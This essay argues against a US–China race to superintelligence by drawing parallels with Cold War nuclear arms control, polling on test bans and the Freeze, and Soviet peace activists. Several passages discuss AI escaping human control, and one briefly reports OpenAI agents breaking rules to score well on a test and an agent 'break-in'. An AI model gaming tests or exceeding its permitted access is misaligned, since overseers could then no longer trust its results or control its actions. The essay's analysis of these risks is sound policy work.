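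The argument that both sides would lose is more direct for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country can own thousands of warheads for decades without a disaster, so disarmers also had to argue that having the weapons could lead to their use. Campaigners against AI racing don't need that step, because building and running a superintelligent system may itself cause a disaster if it escapes control, even if no country attacks another.

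Rendall and colleagues warn that an American race to superintelligence could go wrong in three ways: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, or people could lose control of AI. The first possibility reverses the adversary argument, since racing might provoke a serious Chinese effort and leave the United States behind.

The danger of war comes partly from fear that a rival will soon gain a decisive advantage. A government with that fear might attack first, or might let automated systems make nuclear decisions to save time. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, because it would struggle to overcome some countermeasures. Rendall and his co-authors reply that governments could still act on a mistaken fear of a first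 strike. They also think politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them careless about losing control but less likely to start a war to prevent it.

Loss of control is the part of the argument that has no close precedent. A race would leave less time, money and staff for safety research. It would also encourage secrecy, and the developer most willing to skip precautions might finish first.

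In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use game theory to argue that racing is against a country's own interest. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's payoff is 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe. They also lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the first country to build AGI might not dominate the others if a rival could steal its model or sabotage its data centres.

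| Payoffs after both changes | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 3, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **We race** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. The table only partly supports this, because racing is never the worse choice. Our payoff is 3 for either choice if the rival restrains itself, but if the rival races, it is 1 for racing and 0 for restraint.

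The argument therefore depends on whether one country's restraint makes the other's more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does, because a country that races convinces its rival that it must race too. They take no position on what to do if the rival will race regardless, which is what the adversary argument assumes. They add that their numbers may be too favourable to racing, since human extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival.

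### Two objections

Sceptics object that nobody has shown that people would lose control of advanced AI. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI systems pose a large threat to human existence or that they pose none. In a survey the same year, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. The survey shows that many specialists take the danger seriously, but their opinions are not the kind of evidence that Bikini provided. Current models sometimes break rules to score well on a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July, but the claim that a much more capable model would resist every attempt to stop it is still a forecast.

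The other objection comes from people who accept the danger but think a careful country should develop advanced AI first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States slow down at the critical moment and use some of that lead to work on safety.

Rendall and his co-authors reply that this plan needs a lot of luck. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking, and the American government would have to care enough about safety to use its lead to improve it. They see little sign of such concern in the Trump administration. They add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also help someone become a dictator in America.

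Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue against relying on the winner's skill. Even if researchers learn to make AI do exactly what its owners want, a small group could use it to seize power, a frightened rival could start a war, and people could hand over decisions to AI bit by bit until they no longer governed themselves. Rapid change could also cause one breakdown after another until society failed to recover. Technical success would remove one way the winner could lose, just as Sagan's burrowing warheads would have removed the smoke but left the risk of retaliation.

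The argument that a race leaves less time for safety research is less decisive. If a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. But safety researchers also learn from stronger models and can use them as assistants, so a slower pace would delay some of their work. A slowdown helps most when researchers have a lot of safety work left that they can do with existing models.

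### How bad the rival's victory would have to be

We can compare the two dangers on one scale. Let our victory be worth 1 to us, a catastrophe 0, and the rival's victory *v*. If *v* is 0, the rival's victory is as bad as the catastrophe, and if *v* is 1, we don't mind who wins. The other numbers are invented.

Suppose that racing carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and, if there is none, gives us an 80 per cent chance of winning. Slowing down alone reduces the risk to 10 per cent but also cuts our chance of winning to 60 per cent. If both sides slow down, the risk is 10 per cent and our chance of winning stays at 80 per cent. The expected values are:

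- Racing: 0.8 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*) = 0.64 + 0.16*v*
- Slowing alone: 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4*v*) = 0.54 + 0.36*v*
- Slowing together: 0.9 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*) = 0.72 + 0.18*v*

| Value of the rival's victory (*v*) | Racing | Slowing alone | Slowing together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| **0.25** | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| **0.5** | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| **0.75** | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| **1** | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

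Racing is better than slowing alone when *v* is below 0.5, equally good at 0.5, and worse above it. A mutual slowdown is better than racing at every value of *v* in the table, including 0, so even someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction should prefer a mutual slowdown to racing, provided that China does slow down.

Much of the disagreement about *v* comes from how people value the distant future. Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years at its 1983 population, some 500 trillion people would be born. Anyone who counts all those lives will regard extinction as so much worse than a Chinese victory that *v* is close to 1. But Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent. Those future people would then live under it, and *v* could be low or even negative. The Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" implies a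 negative *v*.

The break-even point also depends on how much one country's slowdown reduces the risk. If China races on, it may cause the catastrophe that America was trying to avoid. If an American slowdown cut the risk from 20 to 18 per cent, slowing alone would be better only when *v* was above about 0.88. If it cut the risk to 5 per cent, the break-even point would fall to about 0.32.

Aschenbrenner's objection changes the calculation more, because it makes the risk depend on who wins. Suppose that a Chinese victory leads to catastrophe 40 per cent of the time, while an American one does so 10 per cent of the time after a race and 5 per cent after a slowdown. With the same chances of winning as before, the total risk is 16 per cent from racing and 19 per cent from slowing alone, so racing would be better for any *v* between 0 and 1. With the other figures unchanged, this result holds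 only if a Chinese victory leads to catastrophe more than 25 per cent of the time, which is two and a half times the risk from an American victory after a race. Nobody has shown that the difference is so large. If a mutual slowdown halved the risk from a Chinese victory, the total would fall to 8 per cent, so an agreement would still be better than a race.

### A danger that governments have not seen

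The main difference between the two debates is that nuclear destruction had been demonstrated. Leaders could still play it down, as Mao Zedong did in 1957 when he told a meeting of communist leaders in Moscow that if half of humanity died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone. Mao did not dispute that the bombs worked, but he put a higher value on what would survive.

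No event has shown the danger of losing control of AI as Hiroshima showed that of nuclear weapons, so the danger can restrain two governments only if both come to believe in it. Suppose, in the calculation, that our government was unconvinced and thought the risk was 10 per cent however fast it went. Racing would then be worth 0.72 + 0.18*v*, the same as slowing together, so the government would see nothing to gain from an agreement. It would also prefer racing to slowing alone at every *v* below 1. The same holds for the rival.

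Nuclear winter is a closer precedent for warnings about AI than Hiroshima, because both nuclear winter and an AI disaster are forecasts that nobody can test without causing the disaster. Soviet scientists helped to make nuclear winter credible in Moscow, and some Chinese scientists now warn about AI. But the American and Soviet governments already feared nuclear war when they learned of nuclear winter, whereas AI campaigners have to create the fear as well as explain what follows from it.

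Even a shared fear of superintelligence might not be enough to restrain both governments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for an AI version of nuclear deterrence, in which each country would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. It could work only if both governments thought such a project was extremely dangerous or would give its owner dominance. If they thought it would give its owner dominance, each would also have a stronger motive to build in secret or strike first. Campaigners therefore need governments to fear the technology itself more than they fear a rival owning it.

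An accident could persuade governments faster than an argument, as the fallout on the fishing boat did in 1954. But the July break-in by OpenAI's agents did not persuade Trump, who called the danger a hoax less than two months after the company disclosed the incident.

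## How the rival changes public support

In the 1950s Americans gave pollsters opposite answers about stopping nuclear tests, depending on whether the Soviet Union would stop too. In April 1957 Gallup asked whether the United States should stop testing "if all other nations, including Russia", agreed to stop, and 64 per cent said yes. A year later Gallup asked only whether the United States should stop, and 28 per cent said yes. Both figures appear in *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, a summary the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers issued in September 1996 while campaigning for a complete ban. The coalition treats 1958 as the one exception to decades of steady support, without mentioning that Gallup's question that year was about the United States stopping alone.

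The wording may not explain the whole drop of 36 points. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik between the two polls, and at the end of March 1958 it had announced a halt to its own tests, which some Americans probably regarded as a trick. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) provides a longer and more useful series, with 42 national polls, 18 state polls and one poll of prominent people on nuclear testing. Most of the apparent instability in public opinion disappeared when Graham separated questions about whether America should go on testing from questions about an agreement with the Soviet Union. Between 1946 and 1963 an average of 60 per cent wanted to continue testing, and over much the same period an average of 67 per cent supported an agreement to stop.

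In March 1955, 80 per cent of people polled by the National Opinion Research Center said the United States should continue its hydrogen bomb tests. By Graham's account, at least 60 per cent already supported a treaty against testing at about that time, so at least four in ten Americans seem to have held both views. These views are consistent if people wanted the United States to stop testing only if the Soviet Union stopped too.

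The table shows how support for restraint varied with what the Soviet Union was expected to do. The Minnesota polls covered only that state.

| Date and pollster | What people were asked about | For restraint | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **April 1957, Gallup** | Stopping tests if all other nations agreed to stop | 64% | 28% |
| **April 1958, Gallup** | Stopping American tests | 28% | 60% |
| **May 1958, Minnesota** | Cancelling planned tests after a Soviet proposal that all nations stop | 24% | 62% |
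| **March 1960, Minnesota** | Starting tests again while both sides were observing a pause | 51% | 28% |
| **July 1963, Harris** | A test-ban agreement with the Soviet Union | 73% | 17% |
| **August 1963, Gallup** | Senate approval of the treaty that banned all but underground tests | 61% | 18% |

In 1958 Minnesotans were unwilling to begin a pause in nuclear testing, but by 1960 they were reluctant to end one that the Soviet Union was also keeping. Still, a pause without a treaty had weak support. According to Graham, majorities wanted to resume testing by the middle of 1961, before the Soviet Union resumed its own. Once both countries had resumed, 89 per cent of Minnesotans approved of the American decision.

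In February 1950 Gallup asked whether America should try again to agree on atomic controls with the Russians before it tried to build a hydrogen bomb, and 49 per cent said yes. After President Truman announced that the United States would build the bomb, Gallup asked about an agreement to control both weapons, and 69 per cent said yes. Only the first question asked people to delay an American weapon during negotiations. Graham treats the 20-point rise as a response to Truman's announcement, but some of it may come from people who liked the idea of an agreement and did not want to delay the hydrogen bomb for it.

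### Agreements with a country nobody trusted

Public support for a treaty coexisted with distrust of Moscow. In April 1957, 87 per cent of Minnesotans said that America could not count on Russia to halt its tests if America halted its own. In July, 80 per cent expected Russia to break an agreement to suspend tests, although pollsters mentioned in the question that the Soviet proposal included a plan for supervision.

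The pollster Louis Harris learned how people combined the two attitudes by asking for their reasons. *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows* (Harris, 1963) appeared a week before American negotiators were due in Moscow. It reported that 47 per cent supported an agreement without conditions and another 26 per cent supported one with conditions. For 11 per cent the condition was that Russia kept its word, and for another 11 per cent it was inspection. Of the 17 per cent who opposed an agreement, nearly all (15 per cent of the total) thought Russia would break it.

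In the same survey, 82 per cent approved of Kennedy's decision to resume testing in 1961 after the Soviet Union had done so. Most people therefore favoured a ban, but also ending American restraint if Moscow ended its own. This is close to the strategy that can sustain mutual restraint in a repeated prisoner's dilemma without trust. The treaty did little to create trust. In November 1963, after the Senate had approved it, 73 per cent told Harris that the Soviet signature did not mean Russia had become more peaceful.

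Harris had worked for Kennedy in the 1960 election, and the Democratic National Committee reprinted his article, so it helps to have a second source. Gallup's August figure was lower, at 61 per cent, but Gallup put the question only to the 77 per cent who had heard of the treaty. If the 61 per cent is a share of that group, about 47 per cent of all adults were in favour and 14 per cent against, with the rest undecided or unaware of the treaty. Supporters still outnumbered opponents by more than three to one.

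Graham thinks the peace groups misread public opinion. They put most of their effort into warning about fallout, but only about 10 to 20 per cent of the public gave fallout as a reason to stop testing or to support a treaty. They also pressed Eisenhower and Kennedy to begin or prolong a pause in testing, which had much less public support than an agreement. This criticism is less fair to SANE's first advertisement, which called for every country to stop testing.

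He goes further and holds the campaigners indirectly responsible for Kennedy settling for a limited treaty, because they hid from him how popular an agreement was until after he had decided. That seems too strong. Kennedy also had to satisfy two thirds of the Senate, and the dispute over inspections would have remained even if he had known about the public support.

### The Freeze and the Soviet advantage

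In 1982 a *New York Times* and CBS News poll found that 72 per cent of Americans supported a freeze on both countries' arsenals at their present levels. Only 30 per cent would support a freeze that allowed the Soviet Union an advantage in nuclear strength, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*. Sampling error in a national survey is usually a few points, too small to explain the 42-point difference.

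If nobody who opposed a freeze changed sides on hearing that it would favour Moscow, 42 of the 72 points in favour came from people whose support depended on the balance of forces, or nearly three fifths of the Freeze's supporters. Overall support would have fallen below half if opponents had persuaded more than about 52 per cent of these conditional supporters that a freeze would give the Soviet Union an advantage, because that would have removed more than 22 points.

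This helps to explain why Reagan talked so much about Soviet superiority. Most voters wanted a freeze between equals, and he could leave that preference alone if he persuaded about half of the conditional supporters that the two sides were not equal.

But the 30 per cent does not measure "real" support for the Freeze, because respondents had to assume an answer to the main fact in dispute. Someone who agreed with Forsberg that the two arsenals were in balance could reject a freeze that favoured Moscow and still support the one she had proposed. The answers also do not show why people refused. One person may have expected the Soviet Union to use its advantage, and another may have thought an unequal bargain unfair even if the extra weapons were useless. A fair companion question would have asked the Freeze's opponents whether they would accept a freeze that left the two sides equal and that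 inspectors could check.

Opinion was similar among evangelicals. The National Association of Evangelicals paid for a Gallup poll, reported in Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues*, in which most evangelicals approved of Reagan's military policies but would support a freeze under the right conditions. The magazine calls the results somewhat contradictory, but they are less so if evangelicals, like Harris's respondents in 1963, wanted both strength and an agreement. On several key questions, however, between a quarter and a third of evangelicals had no opinion, about ten percentage points more than among the general public.

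A later poll tested a middle option between acting alone and signing a treaty. The Soviet Union stopped its nuclear tests in August 1985, and in April 1986 Gallup asked whether the United States should also stop for as long as the Soviet pause continued. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Back Atom Test Ban* reported that 56 per cent said yes and 35 per cent said no. Harris had found 69 per cent in favour of an agreement to ban underground tests in November 1984, according to the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers. The 13-point gap is only a rough guide because the pollsters and dates differ, but it fits the earlier pattern. Many more people would match a halt that the rival had already begun than would stop alone, and more still would accept a formal agreement.

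In Gallup's sample, 47 per cent thought that losing nuclear strength was the greater risk of war, while 39 per cent thought that the arms race was. The first group was more reluctant to join the pause. People therefore disagreed about which danger was worse as well as about whether Moscow would keep its word.

The charge of disloyalty also had some success. In a poll for *Time* after the November 1982 referendums, 39 per cent of Americans agreed that the Freeze was led by people whom foreign communists had "duped", a claim *Time* called totally unsupported. Yet the great majority in the same poll rejected Reagan's view that the country needed more nuclear weapons and must not slow its military build-up. At least some people must have believed the accusation and still wanted much of what the campaign wanted.

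### Votes cast after the argument had been made

Poll respondents may never have heard the case against a proposal. The 1982 state referendums are a better test in this respect, because opponents had months to make their case.

Wisconsin voted first, on 14 September. At the end of July a committee that included a National Guard general, leaders of veterans' groups, professors and clergy had warned that a freeze would lock the country into nuclear inferiority and encourage Soviet blackmail. Its statement and the ballot wording are in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Nuclear Freeze (6 of 16)*. Voters decided whether they wanted the American government to work to "negotiate a mutual nuclear weapons moratorium and reduction, with appropriate verification". About three quarters said yes. But the state's Republican governor, Lee Dreyfus, supported the Freeze, and the committee accused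 him of misunderstanding the facts.

The vote in California that November was much closer, with about 52 per cent in favour. Reagan had campaigned there against the proposal. In one of their television advertisements, which The MacNeil/Lehrer Report broadcast, supporters asked how America could stop building bombs "if we can't trust the Russians", and answered that the leaders of the two countries should sit down and find a way. The proposal was for an immediate halt by both countries "in a way that can be checked and verified by both sides".

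The difference between the Wisconsin and California votes can't be attributed to Reagan's argument, because too much else differed. Wisconsin voted on a text calling for negotiations, which commit a country to less than an immediate halt, and it voted on the day of a primary election, when fewer people turn out. The Freeze won in seven other states in November and lost in Arizona. Reports such as NZPA-Reuter's *U.N. backs N-arms freeze* count eight victories because they leave out Wisconsin's earlier vote.

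The day after the November votes, the Heritage Foundation objected that a yes-or-no ballot cannot record what a voter would demand of Moscow. It said many people had used the referendums to express a general hope for fewer nuclear weapons. It also attributed the result to good organisation by the campaigners, generous press coverage and a shortage of local opponents.

The objection is partly right. No state asked its citizens whether they would accept a freeze that left the Soviet Union ahead, and the *Times* and CBS poll suggests that most would have said no. A few people may also have voted for the savings, since New Jersey's ballot proposed to "apply the money saved to human needs and tax reduction" and Michigan's would have moved the money to civilian use. But the ballots in Wisconsin, California and New Jersey all mentioned verification and action by both sides. Voters there could distrust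 Moscow and still say yes, because the text already included the conditions that many of Harris's respondents had volunteered in 1963.

The referendums were also advisory. A yes vote did not cancel a missile or close a factory in the voter's state, and voters could judge the Freeze separately from issues such as taxes, which they could not do when choosing between candidates. Graham argues, from cases that end in 1980, that when 70 to 79 per cent of the public supports a policy, the government adopts it and opponents are afraid to attack it. The Freeze had 72 per cent support in the national poll and should have succeeded by this rule, but the Senate blocked it and Reagan attacked it without much harm to himself. The rule may work only when support survives the opponents' main argument. Support for the 1963 treaty did, because Harris's respondents had already taken Soviet cheating into account,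 but much of the Freeze's support was more fragile.

### Asking about AI and China

Pollsters often ask people to choose between speed and safety in AI without saying what China would do. In the spring of 2025 Gallup gave more than 3,000 American adults such a choice. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, founded to help America compete with China in technology. The project had no obvious interest in this result, which makes the finding more believable.

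In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a survey of 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute was campaigning for almost the same position, which is a reason to be more suspicious of its choice of questions.

Both results resemble the 72 per cent for a freeze in general. They suggest that many Americans would accept slower progress in return for safety, but accepting a Chinese lead is a different matter. An opponent of restraint could accept both figures and still expect support to fall if people had to assume that China would carry on. That would be a reasonable guess given the evidence from 1957 and 1982, though the size of the fall could be quite different. Americans had lived with the Soviet threat for years before pollsters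 asked them about the Freeze, whereas many people have given little thought to what a Chinese lead in AI would mean.

Asking people to choose between beating China and cooperating with it can also mislead, because they may want both. The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe avoided this problem in a survey experiment that YouGov ran with 2,000 American adults in June 2018. They randomly assigned people to read different short texts about an AI arms race with China, including one that stressed staying ahead and another that stressed the dangers of racing. Everyone then rated two statements separately, one that America should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, and the other that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race. On average, people leaned towards both, and their ratings of the two were almost unrelated. A poll that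 made them choose would have made them look divided. The survey is old, however, and predates ChatGPT.

Random assignment also solves the problem with Gallup's 1957 and 1958 questions, which different people answered a year apart. A pollster could ask one group whether the United States should slow AI development, a second whether it should do so under an agreement with China, and a third whether it should do so under an agreement that China might be able to break in secret. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of more than about four and a half percentage points would be unlikely to come from chance. Because only the wording would differ, the gap between the first two groups would measure how much support depended on Chinese restraint, and the gap between the second and third would measure how much it depended on verification.

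Such an experiment would help match polls to proposals. PauseAI wants a treaty, so a poll about America slowing down alone would probably understate support for its proposal. A poll about a treaty would probably overstate support for Amodei's plan, which begins with companies in democratic countries before China has agreed to anything. The experiment would not predict a vote, because in a real campaign each side argues that its own version of the question is the right one.

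## Independent voices inside the rival state

In 1981 Scandinavian women marched from Copenhagen to Paris to protest against nuclear weapons, and critics told them to march in Moscow. They did so the following summer, and *Moscow Independent Peace Group* (Stead and Grunberg, 1982) traces this second march to that taunt. About 300 people travelled 3,000 miles by foot, boat and train from Stockholm through Leningrad and Moscow to Minsk. The Soviet Peace Committee, the official body that received them, accepted slogans against nuclear weapons in both East and West. But Soviet organisers would not let the march finish in Moscow, saying that would look like a direct threat to the government.

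The taunt contained two accusations. The first was that Western protesters sided with the Soviet Union. The second was that protest could weaken only the democracies, since nobody in Moscow was free to demand the same restraint. An independent Soviet movement would have largely answered the first, because it is hard to call Western campaigners friends of Moscow when they support people the KGB is arresting. To answer the second, the movement also had to be large and free enough to put pressure on the Soviet government.

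### An appeal to both blocs

European Nuclear Disarmament (END) made the search for independent allies in the Soviet bloc part of its programme. The historian E. P. Thompson, who had left the British Communist Party in 1956 over the Soviet invasion of Hungary, drafted its founding appeal of April 1980. The appeal, which appears in the Bertrand Russell Peace Foundation's *European Nuclear Disarmament*, did not apportion blame between the blocs, stating that "guilt lies squarely upon both parties". It called on the Soviet Union to stop producing the SS-20 missile and on the United States not to go ahead with cruise and Pershing II missiles. It also committed supporters to defending the right of citizens in both halves of Europe to join the campaign, and to being loyal "not to 'East' or 'West', but to each other".

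A critic could argue that END's terms favored the Soviet Union. END wanted a nuclear-free Europe "from Poland to Portugal", which stopped at the Soviet border, and a halt to SS-20 production would have left the existing missiles in place. But the appeal also asked both superpowers to withdraw all their nuclear weapons from European territory, and by 1982 END's slogan was "no cruise, no Pershing II, no SS 20s".

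Late in 1982 Yuri Zhukov, chairman of the Soviet Peace Committee and a political commentator for *Pravda*, accused END and similar groups of fuelling the Cold War, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *West European and Soviet peace movements wage war of words*. He objected to their "concepts of equal responsibility" for the arms race and to their ties with unofficial groups in Eastern Europe. Ken Coates of the Russell Foundation replied that "the price of a nonaligned movement" was "that it be nonaligned". He added that only such a movement could win enough support in the West to stop the NATO missiles.

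Western officials suspected that the campaigners were cultivating dissidents to look independent. Coates's reply shows that the campaigners did have a tactical motive. But their contacts with dissidents also angered the one Soviet organisation that could arrange visas, meetings and marches for them.

### The Moscow Trust Group

On 4 June 1982, eleven people invited Western reporters to a Moscow flat and announced a Group to Establish Trust Between the USSR and the USA. Their spokesman, Sergei Batovrin, was a young artist and the son of a Soviet diplomat. *Documents of the Soviet Groups to Establish Trust* (1984), compiled by the staff of the US government's Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, includes their founding appeal. They said they did not wish to accuse either government of aggressive designs. They wanted ordinary citizens of both countries to join politicians in disarmament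 talks. They also wanted scientists to agree on a single mathematical method for comparing the two arsenals, and both governments to distribute a joint bulletin on the negotiations.

The group also collected proposals from the Soviet public. One was to exchange schoolchildren, including the children of leaders, to discourage a surprise attack. Others were for a Soviet-American marriage bureau and cheaper international telephone calls, since one minute cost the average worker seven hours' pay. Like the Freeze, the group asked for mutual restraint, calling on both governments to stop nuclear tests. But its members told Western visitors that they agreed with Soviet disarmament policy and were not dissidents.

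The authorities suppressed them anyway. Within weeks the KGB had confined several members to their flats and cut off their telephones. During the Scandinavian march, a court sent Yuri Medvedkov, a geographer, and Yuri Khronopulo, a physicist, to a detention centre for 15 days as "hooligans". In August police seized 88 of Batovrin's anti-war paintings and put him in a psychiatric hospital for a month, where doctors made him take 21 pills a day. In October 1983 a court sentenced another founder, Oleg Radzinsky, to a year in prison and five years of exile. The group said the evidence was a short story and a play found in his desk. Alexander Shatravka received three years in a labour camp for collecting signatures, according to the Peace Calendar (1983), a Canadian newsletter. One member told The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* that police arrested about 50 members in August 1984.

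Zhukov answered Western protests with a long telegram. He denied that anyone in the Soviet peace movement faced repression, dismissed the group as eleven people he had never met, and claimed that over 60 million people had attended official peace events in May and June. His committee often told foreigners that disarmament was everyone's business. But Crisis Magazine's *Independent Soviet Peace Movement* quotes Soviet experts who told a court that modern weapons were so complex that it was "even unwise, to involve the uninitiated" in discussing them.

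*Solidarity in Search of Human Agency* (Gordeeva, 2021) calls the Trust Group the largest and most prominent unofficial peace group in the late Soviet Union. It was still tiny, claiming 900 signatures by October 1982 and 2,000 active people a year later. About half the founders had applied to emigrate and been refused, so some Westerners wondered whether peace was their main concern. London colleagues who had worked with Medvedkov were surprised to hear he had been campaigning, and one said he had never mentioned the subject during two long evenings of discussion in June 1982. The members insisted that their peace work had nothing to do with their visa applications, and Batovrin turned down an offer to leave the country while he was in hospital. They were brave, but a small group with many would-be emigrants could not show how many Soviet citizens wanted restraint.

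The group did help its Western supporters answer the charge of partisanship. SANE, Mobilization for Survival, Greenpeace USA and other American organisations wrote to Brezhnev demanding Batovrin's release, and END and CND also protested. But the arrests strengthened the second accusation. END complained that Reagan used them merely as an example of Soviet hypocrisy, but opponents of restraint could fairly ask how Soviet citizens would ever restrain their government. Mikhail Ostrovsky, a founder whom the authorities had let emigrate, agreed that this was the problem, telling the *New Yorker* that the world would escape the danger of war only if Soviet citizens could demonstrate and press their leaders as Americans did.

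### East Germany and Czechoslovakia

The movement in East Germany was larger and made more demands on its own government. In 1980 Protestant churches there adopted the biblical phrase "Swords into Ploughshares" and printed it on cloth badges. The emblem showed a statue that the Soviet Union had given to the United Nations in 1959, so the authorities could not comfortably call the badge anti-Soviet. Young people wore it on their sleeves until teachers and police began making them remove it in the winter of 1981–82. In February 1982 about 5,000 people attended a peace forum in a Dresden church. Many of them wanted a civilian alternative to military service and an end to military lessons in schools.

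These activists had two advantages over the Moscow group. The Protestant church gave them meeting places that the state did not run. Many East Germans also watched West German television and knew about the protests against the new missiles, as Peace Magazine's *Détente from Below* points out.

Charter 77, the Czechoslovak human rights movement whose first spokesmen included the playwright Václav Havel, was more wary of Western disarmers. In a 1985 essay, Havel explained that official propaganda had made the word "peace" ridiculous to many Czechs, and that he did not trust a state at war with its own citizens to keep peace with its neighbours. Even so, in March of that year, Charter 77 supporters issued the Prague Appeal, which called for both superpowers to withdraw their troops and for both alliances to dissolve. In *‘Freedom and Peace Are Indivisible’*, Szulecki considers that spring the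 tipping point in cooperation between peace and human rights movements across Europe.

Havel's view could support either side of the Western debate. Peace campaigners gained an ally who had no illusions about Moscow, but his view also suggested that an arms agreement was worth little until the Soviet bloc allowed more freedom. Vladimir Bukovsky, a dissident who had spent years in Soviet prisons and psychiatric hospitals, went further and told Westerners that their peace movement was serving Soviet interests.

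### Whom to talk to

Western groups had to decide whether to deal with official committees that denounced their friends in independent groups. The leaders of the Scandinavian march chose not to meet the Trust Group, because the route had been hard to negotiate and they feared that anti-Soviet organisations were using the group. Only Grunberg, one of the marchers, went to the flat, with two journalists. Afterwards guards appeared in the hotel and on station platforms. When women flew in to join the march, Soviet officials held them up for three hours and searched all their luggage.

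END's policy was to talk to anyone, as long as both sides could raise difficult subjects such as Afghanistan, Poland and the SS-20s. Boycotting the official committee would have meant losing the chance to argue with people close to the government, while meeting only the committee would have let Zhukov decide who spoke for the Soviet public. *Soviet activist threatened* (Spencer, 1984) describes Canadians who were guests of the committee in November 1983 and still spent eight hours with the Trust Group. Despite his quarrel with END, Zhukov wrote to CND twice that autumn and winter to propose closer cooperation. He presumably valued Western protests against American missiles more than he resented the protesters' contacts with independent activists.

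### Scientists with access to power

In August 1983 ten members of the Trust Group with academic degrees wrote to Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, offering to contribute to his meetings with Western peace groups. Velikhov headed a new committee of scientists against the nuclear threat. He did not reply, and the Academy immediately sent Trust Group members who worked there out of Moscow on what the members called senseless business trips. In an open letter the next month, they asked whether the Academy was making them choose between their jobs and their peace work. They had also written to Yevgeny Chazov, a co-founder of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), who answered that his committee had no conference planned.

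Velikhov had access to the Soviet leadership that the Trust Group could never obtain. He accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev on a visit to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser when Gorbachev took power three months later. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) describes how he and his colleagues used this access. Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Soviet space research institute, led studies of Reagan's plan for a missile defence in space. The scientists advised the Soviet leadership not to build a similar system and to rely on much cheaper countermeasures. Velikhov signed the agreement for the 1986 seismic stations after spending a weekend consulting colleagues and seeking the government's approval.

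He also let Americans check some of Washington's claims. In 1987 he took a group that included three members of Congress to the disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk. They concluded that it was an early-warning radar and not suited to directing a missile defence, but its location still broke the treaty. In 1989 he showed another group a laser site in Kazakhstan that a Pentagon publication had linked to a secret Soviet version of Reagan's programme. They found only low-powered lasers. Unlike petitions, these visits gave Americans direct evidence about Soviet strength.

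These scientists belonged to an older network. Since 1957 the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, had brought together scientists from both blocs for private discussions. IPPNW did the same for doctors from 1980, and its Soviet co-founder, Chazov, was the Kremlin's leading cardiologist. In *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Russian archives and interviews to study how such contacts affected Soviet policy on nuclear tests, missile defence and conventional forces. He concludes that the contacts were at times crucial in encouraging moderate responses over hard-line ones, because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

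Evangelista's finding concerns international networks and does not directly compare scientists with dissidents. But this kind of influence depends on decision-makers listening, and the Trust Group could not even get an answer from Velikhov. In a centralised state very few people could reach the leaders, but a persuaded leader could act without winning over a parliament or the voters.

The evidence has weaknesses. In 1994 Evangelista said the Soviet archives held less than one might hope (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). Interviews partly fill the gap, but participants have reason to remember their own advice as important, as do the three physicists who wrote the 2026 account. The advice on missile defence also suited a government short of money, so Gorbachev might have taken the same course without it. The seismic stations are better evidence, because the Soviet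 government had resisted foreign inspection since the 1950s, yet Americans were at work in Kazakhstan six weeks after Velikhov signed.

Soviet insiders who dissented publicly could lose their access to the leadership. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, could argue against nuclear tests in person with ministers and with Khrushchev. In 1968, after his essay calling for cooperation with the West and freedom of thought appeared abroad, the authorities removed him from secret work. They exiled him to Gorky in 1980. Chazov, by contrast, had signed a public letter against Sakharov in 1973, which Western critics brought up when IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

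The dissidents' influence was less direct. *Detente from below*, a retrospective by the Finnish peace organisation Rauhanliitto, credits END and its partners with giving moral strength to the movements that helped bring down the Berlin Wall. If so, END and its partners did more to end the conflict than to control the weapons. The scientists have a stronger claim to have changed Soviet arms policy.

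### China's AI safety experts

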